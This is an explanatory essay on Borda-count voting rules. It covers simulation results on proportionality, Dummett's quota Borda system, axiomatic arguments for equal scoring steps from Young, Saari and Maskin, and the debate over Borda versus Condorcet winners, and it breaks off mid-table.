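k-Borda looks surprisingly fair to minorities in simulated elections without parties. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) generated elections with 50 voters from a wide range of models and checked how often 14 existing rules broke 13 conditions. One of these, Dummett's condition, requires that if at least ℓn/k of the n voters rank the same ℓ candidates above all others, all ℓ of them win one of the k seats. With seven candidates, k-Borda broke this condition in 4.4 percent of cases, compared with 32.6 percent for committees chosen at random. It also failed to elect a candidate with at least n/k first places in 3.1 percent of cases.

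Across all 13 conditions, k-Borda had the lowest average failure rate of the existing rules, 2.1 percent. The single transferable vote averaged 4.8 percent, although it never broke Dummett's condition. Some of the conditions concern majorities and Condorcet winners, so the average does not measure proportionality. Caiata and colleagues suggest that individually popular candidates also tend to form committees that represent different groups well.

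Parties weaken that connection, because a minority party's candidates may be popular only among its own supporters. In *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, Boratyn and Stolicki (2026) simulated elections with 3 to 10 parties and up to 24 seats per district. Each district had 1,024 voters, and every party ran enough candidates to fill all the seats. In the main models, voters again ranked candidates by distance, but candidates of the same party were close together.

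Ranked ballots have no obvious equivalent of a party's vote share, so Boratyn and Stolicki used its share of all the points. In one of their examples, four candidates from two parties compete for three seats, and ten voters cast these ballots:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
| 3 | A2 | A1 | B1 | B2 |
| 2 | B1 | B2 | A1 | A2 |
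| 2 | B2 | B1 | A1 | A2 |

The Borda scores are 19 for A1, 16 for B1, 15 for A2 and 10 for B2. Party A has 34 of the 60 points (57 percent) and wins two of the three seats (67 percent). This gives it a mild advantage, but no other division of three seats would match its share of the points more closely.

In the simulations, k-Borda was usually the least proportional of the six rules and strongly favored large parties. Bloc had the same bias to a lesser degree. The most proportional rule was usually a version of proportional approval voting. Voters approve their top k candidates, and each additional winner a voter approves adds less to the committee's score. Chamberlin–Courant was fairly proportional when there were many parties, but less so with few parties and many seats.

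Larger districts usually make an electoral system more proportional, but they made no difference under k-Borda. The example with two blocs suggests why. If voters rate a party's candidates about equally, the candidates' scores are close together, and an extra seat goes to another member of the leading party. Using Borda points as the benchmark may slightly exaggerate the bias, because they understate differences in support. The bloc with 60 percent of the voters has only 56 percent of the points. But winning all three seats is far out of proportion to either figure.

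### Dummett's quota Borda system

Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, names Dummett and Saari as two of the main advocates of using Borda's rule in real elections. Dummett defended Borda's compromises against majority rule, but he did not think k-Borda alone was enough for a parliament. His proposal for filling several seats, the quota Borda system, reserves seats for sufficiently large minorities and uses Borda scores to decide who gets them.

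Schulze (2002), in *On Dummett's 'Quota Borda System'*, quotes the full procedure. The quota is n/(k + 1), and a group solidly supports a set of candidates if every voter in the group ranks those candidates, in any order, above all others.

1. Any candidate ranked first by more than a quota of voters wins a seat.
2. The tellers look for pairs of candidates with solid support. More than one quota entitles a pair to at least one seat, and more than two quotas to both. If only one of the two can win, it is the one with the higher Borda score.
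3. They do the same for sets of three, four and more, counting any seats that members of the set won at earlier stages.
4. Any seats still empty go to the remaining candidates with the highest Borda scores.

With blocs of 60 and 40 percent and three seats, the quota is 25 percent. No candidate has more than 20 percent of the first places, and no pair has more than 20 percent solid support. At the third stage, the larger bloc wins two seats because its 60 percent is more than two quotas, and the smaller bloc wins one because its 40 percent is more than one quota. The voters don't have to agree on an order to get this result, whereas under k-Borda or Dowdall they would.

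They do have to rank all of their favorites above every other candidate. The economist Nicolaus Tideman, whom Schulze quotes, objected that a voter who places a single outsider among a group's candidates no longer counts towards the group. Suppose 16 of the 40 percent rank A1 third, ahead of one of their own three candidates. Only 24 percent of the electorate now solidly supports the B candidates, just short of the quota. The smaller bloc loses its seat to the third A candidate, who wins it on Borda scores.

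Quotas also leave a lot to the Borda scores, as one of Schulze's examples shows. It has 100 voters and three seats:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A C D B E |
| 39 | B C D A E |
| 11 | D A B E C |
| 10 | D B A E C |

A and B each have more than the quota of 25 first places. The 79 voters who rank one of them first all prefer C to D for the remaining seat. Under any version of the single transferable vote, C wins it, because A and B's 29 surplus votes all pass to C. Quota Borda gives the seat to D, whose Borda score is 242 to C's 237, because the other 21 voters rank C last. Under this rule, the 79 voters have enough solid support to elect three of the four candidates A, B, C and D, but they cannot choose which three.

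Dummett's main complaint about the single transferable vote was that it was "quasi-chaotic". A few votes can decide who drops out early, which changes the transfers and the rest of the count. Schulze answers with an election in which quota Borda reacts in the same way, and both winners lose their seats because one voter ranks one of them higher. There are 100 voters and two seats, so the quota is 33⅓. D has 34 first places and wins a seat at once, and B wins the other at the third stage. Then one voter changes their ranking from DEBCA to BDECA. D now has only 33 first places and misses the quota. At the second stage, C takes a seat for the pair C and D. C also belongs to the set that had earned B a seat, so that set no longer gives B a seat, and the last one goes to E on Borda scores.

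Dummett told a British commission on electoral reform in 1998 that nobody had ever used his system, though a conference in Belfast with representatives of all parties had voted it the best. Geller's *Single transferable vote with borda elimination* proposes keeping the quotas and transfers of the single transferable vote but eliminating the candidate with the lowest Borda score instead of the one with the fewest current first places. This would deal with Tideman's objection in the example above. As two of the B candidates drop out, most of their votes pass to the third, who ends up with almost 35 percent and wins a seat.

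## What justifies equal steps between ranks?

Borda called his method "election by order of merit", as Barnett notes, and defended its equal steps as an estimate of the merit behind each place. If a voter ranks the candidates ABC, that voter may judge B's merit to be anywhere between A's and C's, and nothing on the ballot suggests that it is closer to one than to the other. Borda concluded that A's lead over B should count as much as B's lead over C. He added that, since all voters are equal, a given place should stand for the same degree of merit on every ballot.

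One objection to equal steps is that rankings don't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. A voter who likes A and B almost equally but strongly dislikes C submits the same ballot as one who strongly prefers A and sees little difference between B and C. Borda's argument allows for this, because he treated equal steps as the best guess when the strength of a voter's preferences is unknown. In a large electorate, the errors roughly cancel if about as many of these voters place B close to A as place B close to C, but not if nearly everyone who ranks B second thinks B is barely better than the last candidate.

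The guess also depends on the scale. Halfway between 1 and 100 is 50.5 measured by differences, but 10 measured by ratios. The fact that B could be anywhere between A and C therefore justifies equal steps only with a further assumption about how merit is distributed.

### From merits to weights

Suppose each voter's rating of each candidate is drawn independently from the same distribution, and voters rank the candidates by these ratings. A natural weight for place j is then the average rating of the candidate in that place.

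If every merit between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform distribution), the average gaps between neighboring candidates are equal. Joining the ends of the line from 0 to 1 makes a circle, and the point where they meet can be treated as one more random point. With m candidates, there are then m + 1 points, which cut the circle into m + 1 arcs. By symmetry, each arc has the same average length, 1/(m + 1). The gaps between neighboring candidates are m − 1 of these arcs, so they are equal on average, which gives Borda weights.

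An exponential distribution has many small merits and a few large ones. If the average merit is 1, the average gap between places j and j + 1 is 1/j. The merits can be pictured as the lifetimes of m light bulbs that are switched on together, with the last bulb to fail in first place, the one before it in second, and so on. With exponential lifetimes, a bulb that has burned for a while is as likely to last another hour as a new one. So while j bulbs are still burning, the next failure comes, on average, after 1/j of the average lifetime.

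With four candidates, the gaps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The following table sets first place to 1 and last place to 0 and adds two other distributions:

| Rule or distribution of merits | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, uniform merits | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Normal merits (a bell curve) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Exponential merits | 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Pareto merits with exponent 3 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0 |
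| Dowdall | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |

Borda weights are also nearly right when candidates' merits follow a bell curve. With three candidates, they are exactly right for any symmetrical distribution, because the middle candidate's merit is on average halfway between the other two. The Dowdall weights fall faster than an exponential distribution of merits would justify. They are very close to the weights for a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, where the share of candidates with a merit above x is 1/x³, so outstanding candidates are far ahead of the rest.

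The steps can also grow towards the bottom, because suitable weights depend on the field of candidates. If voters usually face several good candidates and one terrible one, an upside-down exponential distribution, which gives weights of 1, 0.82, 0.55 and 0, may be more realistic.

Accounts of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's proposal differ, probably because he worked out two of these cases. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he imagined that each voter has an urn with an endless supply of balls and draws a number proportional to each candidate's merit. A ballot shows only the order of these numbers. Laplace treated all the numbers that fit the order as equally likely and averaged them, which gave the weights of the Borda count, in the proportions 1, 2, 3 and so on from last place up.

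In *The Analytic Theory of Probabilities*, Laplace also considered a tribunal whose members rank the possible causes of an event by probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, which changes the averages. With four causes, the averages are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, and the gaps between them shrink in the same proportions as the gaps between exponential merits. Laplace meant these weights for judging causes, and he derived Borda's weights for elections.

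### Which weights produce the most welfare?

The same averages also determine which voting rule gives the highest total utility on average, where a voter's utility is what they gain from a candidate's victory. Suppose all voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution, which favors no candidate in advance. The average utility of a jth choice is then the same for every voter, so adding these averages over all the ballots gives each candidate's expected total utility. A scoring rule that uses the averages as weights elects the candidate with the highest expected total, and no voting rule of any kind can do better on average with the same ballots.

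According to *Optimal Voting*, Weber first showed that Borda is the best rule for uniform utilities as the electorate grows, and Boutilier and colleagues later proved the general version for any number of voters. The result is a good defense of Borda, but only when utilities are spread fairly evenly. For exponential utilities, the best weights are in the third row of the table.

Adding utilities is also a choice. Multiplying them instead penalizes any result that leaves somebody with almost nothing. *Optimal Voting* proves that the best weights in a large electorate are then the average logarithms of the utilities at each rank. For uniform utilities and four candidates, this gives 1, 0.82, 0.55 and 0, the same weights as the upside-down exponential distribution. So even if merits are evenly spread, as Borda assumed, the steps should be larger near the bottom when protecting the least satisfied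 voters matters more than total utility. The best weights approach anti-plurality if only the unhappiest voter counts, at least when utilities have a floor above zero, and plurality if only the happiest voter counts.

Real voters' utilities aren't independent, because people with similar views like the same candidates. *Optimal Voting* simulated this with 100 voters and 20 candidates placed at random in a space of opinions, where voters got more utility from nearby candidates. When that space was a cube, Borda did almost exactly as well as the best weights a computer search found. With other kinds of dependence, it sometimes did clearly worse.

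A rule that does well on average can still do very badly in some cases. In the earlier example where D was the second choice of all 100 voters, each voter might value their first choice at 1 and everyone else at almost nothing. Borda would still elect D, although A would have pleased 40 people. Boutilier and colleagues found that a lottery based on the Dowdall weights comes close to the best protection any rule can offer against such cases. Their result supports using the weights to set the odds in a lottery, but it doesn't carry over to elections where the highest total wins.

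### Geometric weights

Kondratev and Nesterov, with Egor Ianovski, argue for a different pattern without appealing to utilities. They reason that if every voter ranks the same candidate first, removing that candidate should not change the order of the others. The same should hold for a candidate whom everyone ranks last. This matters in sports, where officials may disqualify a winner long after the event.

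The two conditions almost determine the weights. When everyone agrees on first place, the others compete for the weights w2 to wm. When everyone agrees on last place, they compete for w1 to wm−1. Both lists must give the same ranking of the remaining m − 1 candidates as the rule for m − 1 candidates, so one list must be a rescaled version of the other. This requires each step to be the same multiple of the step before it. For example, if each step is half the one above, four candidates have steps of 4, 2 and 1, which give weights of 7, 3, 1 and 0. With first place set to 1, the weights are 1, 0.43, 0.14 and 0, which fall between the exponential weights and Dowdall's.

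The Borda count is the case in which the multiple is 1, so equal steps pass the test. Steps that shrink or grow at a constant rate also pass, and organizers can choose the rate based on how much they value first places.

Dowdall fails the test because its steps are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, so the second is a third of the first but the third is half of the second. In the earlier profile where Dowdall elected a candidate whom most voters ranked last, A finished just ahead of B. If a new candidate, S, joins that contest and all 100 voters rank S first, A scores 36, B 36.5 and C 35.83, which puts B ahead of A. If officials then disqualify S and recount, A overtakes B, even though all the voters agreed about S.

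### Young's four conditions

The mathematician H. Peyton Young took a more abstract approach in 1974. He asked which properties a voting rule should have, and proved that only the Borda count has four particular ones. Merlin (2003), in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules*, sets out the theorem. It concerns rules that select one or more winners, with ties allowed, and the four conditions are these:

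- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike. This excludes a bonus for the incumbent or the status quo.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of voters have at least one winner in common, the combined electorate elects exactly the winners they share.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins. This excludes a reversed Borda count, which rewards low places, and a rule that always declares a tie.
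- Cancellation: if every one-to-one contest is a tie, all the candidates tie.

Consistency excludes rules such as Black's, which uses Borda scores only when there is no Condorcet winner. Condorcet's example with 60 voters has no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule elects B, who has the highest Borda score. In a second group of 12 voters, 8 vote BAC and 4 vote ABC, so B is the Condorcet winner and wins again. But when the two groups vote together, A beats both B and C by 37 to 35, and Black's rule elects A. The Borda count elects B in all three cases because the scores of the combined electorate are the sums of the groups' scores.

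Every scoring rule passes that test for the same reason, so consistency can't explain why the steps should be equal. In another theorem from 1974, Young considered rules that rank all the candidates. He showed that if such a rule treats voters and candidates alike and satisfies a matching version of consistency, it must be a scoring rule, possibly with other scoring rules to break its ties. Cancellation then singles out Borda's weights. These four ballots show how:

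| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | C | A | B |
| 3 | D | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | B | A | D |

Every pair of candidates splits the voters 2–2, so cancellation requires a four-way tie. If first place is worth 1 and last place 0, the scores are

- A: 1 + 3·w3
- B: 3·w2
- C: 1 + w2 + w3
- D: 2

B's score equals D's only if w2 is 2/3, and A's equals D's only if w3 is 1/3, which are the Borda weights. With its usual weights, Dowdall gives D 2.5 points, C 2.08, A 2 and B 1.75. D wins because two first places and two last places earn more under Dowdall than four places nearer the middle.

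An advocate of Dowdall can reasonably reply that D deserves to win, because two of the four voters rank D first and no other candidate has as many first places. Cancellation prevents a rule from counting this in D's favor, because it requires a tie whenever all the pairwise contests are even. Young's theorem is therefore a strong argument for equal steps to people who already think a vote consists of pairwise comparisons, but a much weaker one to others.

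### Saari's symmetry argument

Saari starts from groups of ballots that seem to give no reason to prefer any candidate. One is a ballot and its reverse, such as ABC and CBA. Another is the cycle ABC, BCA and CAB, in which each candidate has one first place, one second and one third. In his view, a fair rule should produce a tie on each group, and adding either group to an electorate should not change the result.

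Every scoring rule ties on the cycle, because each candidate occupies each place once. Only rules with equal steps also tie on a ballot and its reverse, as the 100-voter example showed earlier. Majority comparisons tie on the reversed pair but not on the cycle, so the Borda count is the only one of these methods that treats both groups of ballots as neutral.

The argument gives another explanation of why Borda rejects the majority favourite, A, when 55 voters rank the candidates ABC and 45 rank them BCA. Suppose 45 CAB ballots are added along with 45 of the reverse, BAC, so that the additions cancel each other. The 45 CAB ballots also form 45 cycles with the BCA ballots and 45 of the ABC ballots. Removing these cycles leaves 10 ABC ballots and 45 BAC ballots, on which B beats A by 45 to 10. B's Borda lead over A is 35 points both before and after these changes.

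This argument is only as convincing as its assumption that the cycle carries no information. Defenders of majority rule reject that assumption because removing cycles can change who wins a one-to-one contest. Saari also showed, in a result Merlin summarizes, that of all scoring rules, Borda produces the fewest kinds of inconsistency among its rankings of the full set of candidates and every smaller set.

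### Estimating strength from comparisons

Equal steps also emerge from a statistical model that doesn't mention places at all. The Bradley–Terry model gives every option i a strength, θi, and assumes that the chance of i beating j in a comparison is

e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj).

Suppose every pair of options is compared equally often, as happens when one converts complete rankings into pairwise comparisons. One usually fits the model by choosing the strengths that make the observed results most likely. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Of two options, the stronger one has a higher predicted chance of beating every third option and at least an even chance of beating the weaker one, so it has more predicted wins. Ranking the options by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which are their Borda scores.

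With the 55 ABC and 45 BCA ballots, the fitted model ranks B first and predicts that B will beat A 63 percent of the time, but B ranks above A on only 45 percent of the ballots. The model has one number for each option, which isn't enough to represent both A's narrow win over B and B's unanimous win over C, so fitting B's win over C makes the prediction for A against B less accurate. If some pairs appear much more often than others, the model's ranking may no longer match Borda's.

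### Arrow's condition and Maskin's revision

A more recent argument for equal steps comes from Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow considered rules that turn any profile into a ranking by society. He proved that with three or more candidates, no such rule can meet three requirements at once. First, if everyone prefers one candidate to another, society must too. Second, no single voter may always get their way. Third, society's ranking of two candidates must depend only on how voters rank those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

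The economist Eric Maskin thinks the last condition, IIA, is too strong. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he agrees with its usual purpose, which is to stop a third candidate from splitting the vote. He illustrates this with three Republicans from the 2016 American primaries. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank them Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins a plurality vote, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60 percent. No voter would have changed the order of Kasich and Trump, so plurality violates IIA.

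IIA also rules out something that Maskin wants to keep, as this example shows:

| Profile | 45 voters | 55 voters | A's Borda score | B's Borda score | C's Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ACB | BAC | 145 | 110 | 45 |
| After | ABC | BAC | 145 | 155 | 0 |

The only change is that the 45 voters move C from between A and B to the bottom. Society's order of A and B reverses, which violates IIA. But C isn't splitting anyone's vote, since nobody ranks C first in either case. Maskin argues that when the 45 voters place C between A and B, they probably care more about the difference between A and B than when they place C below both.

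He proves this inference from the weak assumption that an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the three candidates, so every assignment of a given set of utilities to A, B and C is equally likely. If the utilities are 10, 6 and 1, the difference between A and B is 10 − 1 = 9 with C in the middle, 10 − 6 = 4 with C at the bottom, and 6 − 1 = 5 with C at the top. The difference is largest with C in the middle whatever the three numbers are, so it is also largest on average. Without further assumptions, the observer can't tell whether the difference is larger with C at the top or at the bottom.

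With three candidates, one can go a step further than Maskin does. The two differences between neighbors always add up to the difference between first and last, here 4 + 5 = 9. When A and B are neighbors, C is as likely to be above them as below, so the average difference between neighbors is exactly half the average difference between first and last. This is Borda's ratio of one to two, and it holds for any distribution that treats the candidates alike. The exponential weights differ from this ratio only because they depend on whether a gap is at the top or the bottom of a ballot.

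Maskin therefore replaces IIA with a weaker condition, modified IIA, which lets society's ranking of A and B depend only on how each voter orders them and how many candidates each voter places between them. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests that "middle IIA" would be a better name, since a third candidate affects the comparison only by moving into or out of the positions between A and B.

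Plurality still fails, because Rubio's supporters never place him between Kasich and Trump. Instant-runoff voting fails for much the same reason. Dowdall fails too: a CAB ballot puts A 1/6 of a vote ahead of B, and an ABC ballot puts A 1/2 a vote ahead, although no candidate stands between them on either ballot. Modified IIA directly requires a scoring rule to have equal steps, so anyone who thinks that preferring a first choice to a second matters more than preferring a ninth to a tenth will reject the condition. Maskin's theorem is valuable because it doesn't start by assuming a scoring rule.

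### Maskin's theorem

The theorem states that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies modified IIA and five other conditions:

- It produces a ranking for every possible profile.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all candidates alike.
- If A rises relative to B on some ballots, A doesn't fall relative to B in society's ranking, and a previous tie between them breaks in A's favor.
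- If several separate groups all arrive at the same ranking, without ties, the candidate at its top also comes first when the groups vote together.

Continuity means, roughly, that if A ranks at least as high as B in every profile of a series that approaches some final profile, A also does so in the final one.

The last condition, ranking consistency, is much weaker than Young's consistency because it applies only when the groups agree on the entire ranking. Maskin knows of no voting method in use that violates it. Instant-runoff voting satisfies all the conditions except modified IIA. Majority comparisons satisfy all except the first, because they can form a cycle instead of a ranking. Among the usual methods, modified IIA is therefore the condition that sets Borda apart.

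The central idea of the proof needs only three kinds of ballot, ABC, BCA and CAB, the ones that form a majority cycle.

1. Suppose a third of the voters cast each ballot. If society ranked A above B, then renaming the candidates, so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, would put B above C. Doing it again would put C above A. But each renaming only changes which voters cast which ballot, so all three results would have to hold for the same profile. That would be a cycle, which a ranking cannot contain. The same argument excludes B above A, so A and B tie.

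2. On ABC and CAB ballots, A is directly above B. Modified IIA therefore makes these two ballots interchangeable when society compares A with B. As long as a third of the voters cast BCA, A and B tie, however the other two thirds divide between ABC and CAB.

3. If fewer than a third cast BCA, some voters have raised A above B, so A ranks higher. If more than a third do, B ranks higher.

The Borda count gives the same answer. ABC and CAB ballots each put A one point ahead of B, and a BCA ballot puts B two points ahead of A. If voters cast only these three ballots, A and B tie when exactly one third of them cast BCA. Because candidates are treated alike, the result also holds for the other two pairs.

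The profile with 55 ABC and 45 BCA ballots belongs to this family. Since 45 percent is more than a third, the conditions force society to rank B above A, even though 55 percent of voters prefer A. Replacing modified IIA with Arrow's original condition would lead to the same conclusion, because on these three ballots the order of A and B already determines how many candidates are between them. Majority comparisons avoid this result only because they don't produce a ranking when the cycle appears.

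For other profiles, Maskin shows that whenever A and B have equal Borda scores, one can build the profile from four simple ones in which A and B must tie by symmetry. In one of them, half the voters rank A two places above B and the other half rank B two places above A. Ranking consistency and continuity then imply that A and B also tie in the combined profile.

### Open questions and Gendler's rules

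Maskin's result is about ranking all the candidates, whereas most elections only need a winner. In an earlier draft he adapted the conditions to rules that choose only a winner, but only for a restricted class of them, and he leaves the general case open. He also assumes that no voter is indifferent between two candidates. Kim has since extended the theorem to allow indifferent voters when there are three candidates.

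The proof also makes two more technical assumptions. The first is that the voters form a continuum, like the points on a line, rather than a finite set, so that any share of the electorate can cast any ballot. This guarantees that ties occur, which the proof depends on. The second is continuity. Without it, a rule could agree with Borda everywhere except on a few profiles that Borda leaves tied.

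With three candidates, Maskin's result depends on ranking consistency. In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) built a rule that meets all of Maskin's other conditions but disagrees with Borda. It sorts the six possible ballots into two groups, the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB and the cycle ACB, CBA, BAC. The rule counts Borda points separately in each group and then gives more weight to the group with more voters. In one version, it multiplies each group's points by the sum of 2 and the group's share of the electorate.

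Suppose 56 voters rank the candidates ABC, 14 BCA and 30 BAC:

| | Points from the first group (70 voters) | Points from the second group (30 voters) | Borda total | Gendler's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 112 | 30 | 142 | 371.4 |
| B | 84 | 60 | 144 | 364.8 |
| C | 14 | 0 | 14 | 37.8 |

Borda elects B, but Gendler's rule multiplies the first group's points by 2.7 and the second group's by 2.3, and A wins. The rule depends on which cycle a ballot belongs to, which can be worked out from the gap between A and B, so it uses no forbidden information. In the first group, A is either one place above B or two places below, and in the second, either two places above or one place below. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* proves that raising A on a ballot never hurts A against B, so the rule isn't perverse in any obvious way. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would want a rule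 in which a ballot's value depends on how many other voters happen to share its cyclic order.

Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proves that for a finite electorate with four or more candidates, only three rules satisfy modified IIA and treat voters and candidates equally. These are the Borda count, the reversed Borda count and a rule that always declares a complete tie. If society must also follow a unanimous preference between two candidates, only the Borda count remains. The same is true for a continuum of voters. Neither case needs ranking consistency or a separate assumption of continuity, so the theorem is stronger with four candidates than with three.

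This also answers Maskin's question about finite electorates when there are at least four candidates. With three candidates, Gendler's construction still works if there are enough voters, so a further condition is necessary. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend Maskin's theorem to finite electorates by replacing continuity with a requirement, suited to whole numbers of voters, that small changes in voters' preferences don't affect the result too strongly.

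## Should the Borda winner or the majority winner be chosen?

Young's and Maskin's theorems favor the Borda count, but a supporter of majority rule can accept the proofs and reject one of the premises. The two sides disagree about elections in which one candidate beats every rival head-to-head but another has the highest Borda score. Condorcet published the first example of such an election in 1785.

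### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet never named Borda in his book, but Barnett thinks their colleagues would have recognised the "celebrated Geometer" whose method he described. He granted that the method was very simple and that a good choice of values for the places would avoid many of plurality's mistakes. He denied that it would avoid all of them, and he gave this example:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
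|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. With weights (1, s, 0), the scores are 31 + 39s for A, 39 + 31s for B and 11 + 11s for C. B leads A by 8(1 − s), so B wins under any scoring rule that gives a first place more weight than a second (s < 1). Under anti-plurality (s = 1), A and B tie. The usual Borda totals are 109 for B, 101 for A and 33 for C.

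The example proves that no choice of weights can make a scoring rule elect every Condorcet winner, but it doesn't settle whether A deserved to win. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 and 31, and each has 11 last places. Anyone who saw only these totals would pick B, and A beats B by a single vote.

A larger majority doesn't help A, though. Suppose 39 of 100 voters rank the candidates ABC, 18 BAC, 22 BCA and 21 CAB. A now beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 57 to 43. But B has 40 first places to A's 39, and each has 39 second places, so B finishes a point ahead of A whatever a second place is worth.

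### The case for the majority winner

Condorcet argued that the points method relies on irrelevant factors because it lets voters' opinions of C help decide between A and B. In *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, Barberà and Bossert (2025) split a Borda comparison to show how large this influence is. Each voter who prefers A to B adds one point to A's total, plus one for each candidate they rank between the two. Voters who prefer B to A add to B's total in the same way. The difference between the two totals equals the difference between the Borda scores.

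In Condorcet's example, A gets one point over B from each of the 41 voters who prefer A, plus one more from the voter who ranked C between them, for a total of 42. B gets 40 points over A from the voters who prefer B, plus ten more from those who ranked C between them, for a total of 50. B's lead of 8 comes entirely from the ten people who voted BCA. If they had voted BAC, A would have won the Borda count by 111 to 109, although nobody would have changed their mind about A and B.

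With only two candidates, almost everyone accepts majority rule. Maskin cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only method for two options that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and always responds when one gains support. If A should win against B alone, supporters of the Borda count have to explain why adding a candidate as unpopular as C should reverse the result.

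The majority also has a practical objection to electing B, because 41 of the 81 voters would still prefer A after the election and could replace B with A in any later vote between the two. If a Condorcet winner is elected, no majority prefers any one other candidate. A primer on Condorcet voting in the Democracy Reform Primer Series argues that electing the Condorcet winner reflects voters' preferences better, in several respects, than the most common voting methods do.

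Another argument applies when the candidates stand on a single line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favorite in either direction. Suppose the voters are lined up by their favorites, and M is the favorite of the voter in the middle. That voter and everyone further left prefer M to any rival on the right, and together they are a majority. Likewise, the middle voter and everyone further right prefer M to any rival on the left. M is therefore the Condorcet winner, as Duncan Black showed when he revived the subject.

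The Borda count can pass over M. In the earlier election with 55 ABC ballots and 45 BCA ballots, the candidates could be ordered A, B, C from left to right. Voters in the middle of the electorate prefer A, and A wins every majority contest. Borda elects B, but only because C is running. C, a far-right candidate with no chance of winning, therefore shifts the result to the right even though no voter's preferences change.

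### The case for the Borda winner

Dummett answered that C's place on a ballot is relevant because it is evidence of how strongly a voter feels about A and B. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, quotes him as adding that this evidence becomes less crude as options are added. On this view, adding options is bound to change some results. Dummett thought anyone who calls this a fatal defect has already assumed that majorities should decide wherever possible.

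On this view, the ten BCA voters in Condorcet's example reported that they would rather have even C than A, which the 29 BAC voters did not. Majority comparisons discard this information. They also ignore the size of a majority, so A's win by 41 to 40 counts as much as a win by 81 to 0. In the vote on a conference city, 51 people could send everybody to Seattle even though the other 49 ranked it last.

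The complaint that most voters would replace the winner also has a limit, because in some elections it applies to every candidate. Suppose four voters rank four candidates ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. If A wins, three of the four voters would rather have D. Likewise, three prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, and three prefer C to D. More generally, when there are at least as many options as people, the group's preferences can be such that, whatever the group chooses, all but one member prefer the same alternative (Ingham 2013). A majority that wants a different winner therefore does not always show that the method has failed. The complaint is still a strong one, however, when there is a candidate whom no majority would replace.

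### Who is more likely to be the best candidate?

Condorcet also defended majorities as a way of finding the truth. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Risse reports that H. Peyton Young extended this reasoning to several candidates and that it supports both sides.

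Suppose there is a true order of merit, with every order equally likely beforehand, and each voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with probability p. Let r = p/(1 − p). If K pairwise votes agree with a given order, the probability of getting these votes when that order is true is proportional to r^K. In Condorcet's example, K is

- 170 for ABC and 113 for ACB;
- 169 for BAC and 130 for BCA.

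The orders that begin with C have much smaller figures. ABC is the most likely complete order whenever p is above one half. But finding the candidate most likely to be the best requires adding the likelihoods of all the orders in which each candidate comes first, and so comparing r^170 + r^113 for A with r^169 + r^130 for B.

If voters are barely better than coin tosses, r is close to 1, and r^K is roughly 1 + K(r − 1). The candidate with the larger sum of exponents is then more likely to be the best. B's sum is 299 and A's is 283. The difference of 16 is twice the difference between their Borda scores, and the same relationship gives the Borda winner the larger sum for any ballots. As p rises, the largest exponent matters most, and A overtakes B when p is about 51.5 percent. Above that, A is more likely to be the best, but at 60 percent the odds in its favor are only 3 to 2.

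The model treats a voter's judgments of different pairs as independent, which they can't be if the voter must give a complete ranking. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, which may be true for an award jury but not for voters with conflicting interests.

### Should cycles cancel?

Saari, the Borda count's most determined modern defender, claims to have an argument that supporters of majority rule must accept. Risse replied on their behalf. He defends the mathematician John Kemeny's rule rather than plain majority comparisons, which can leave a group with no ranking. Kemeny's rule adopts the ranking that agrees with the largest number of pairwise votes.

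In Condorcet's earlier example with 60 voters, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18 and C beats A by 35 to 25. The ranking BCA agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 votes, ABC with 100 and every other ranking with fewer. B therefore wins, despite losing to A by the narrowest of the three majorities. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because moving that candidate up past any rival gains more votes than it loses.

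Saari objected that the rule is unstable. If the rankings ACB and BAC were tied for the most support among 17,000 voters, one more voter could decide whether B came first or last. Risse answered that a single vote can always be decisive under majority rule, and that a rule that chooses between whole rankings will sometimes move a candidate far up or down the order.

Their main disagreement is about which ballots cancel out. Both accept that a ballot and its exact reverse do. Saari holds that the three ballots of a cycle, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, should cancel as well. This is how Condorcet's 81 ballots divide if one sets the cycles aside:

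| Ballots | Voters | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to A |
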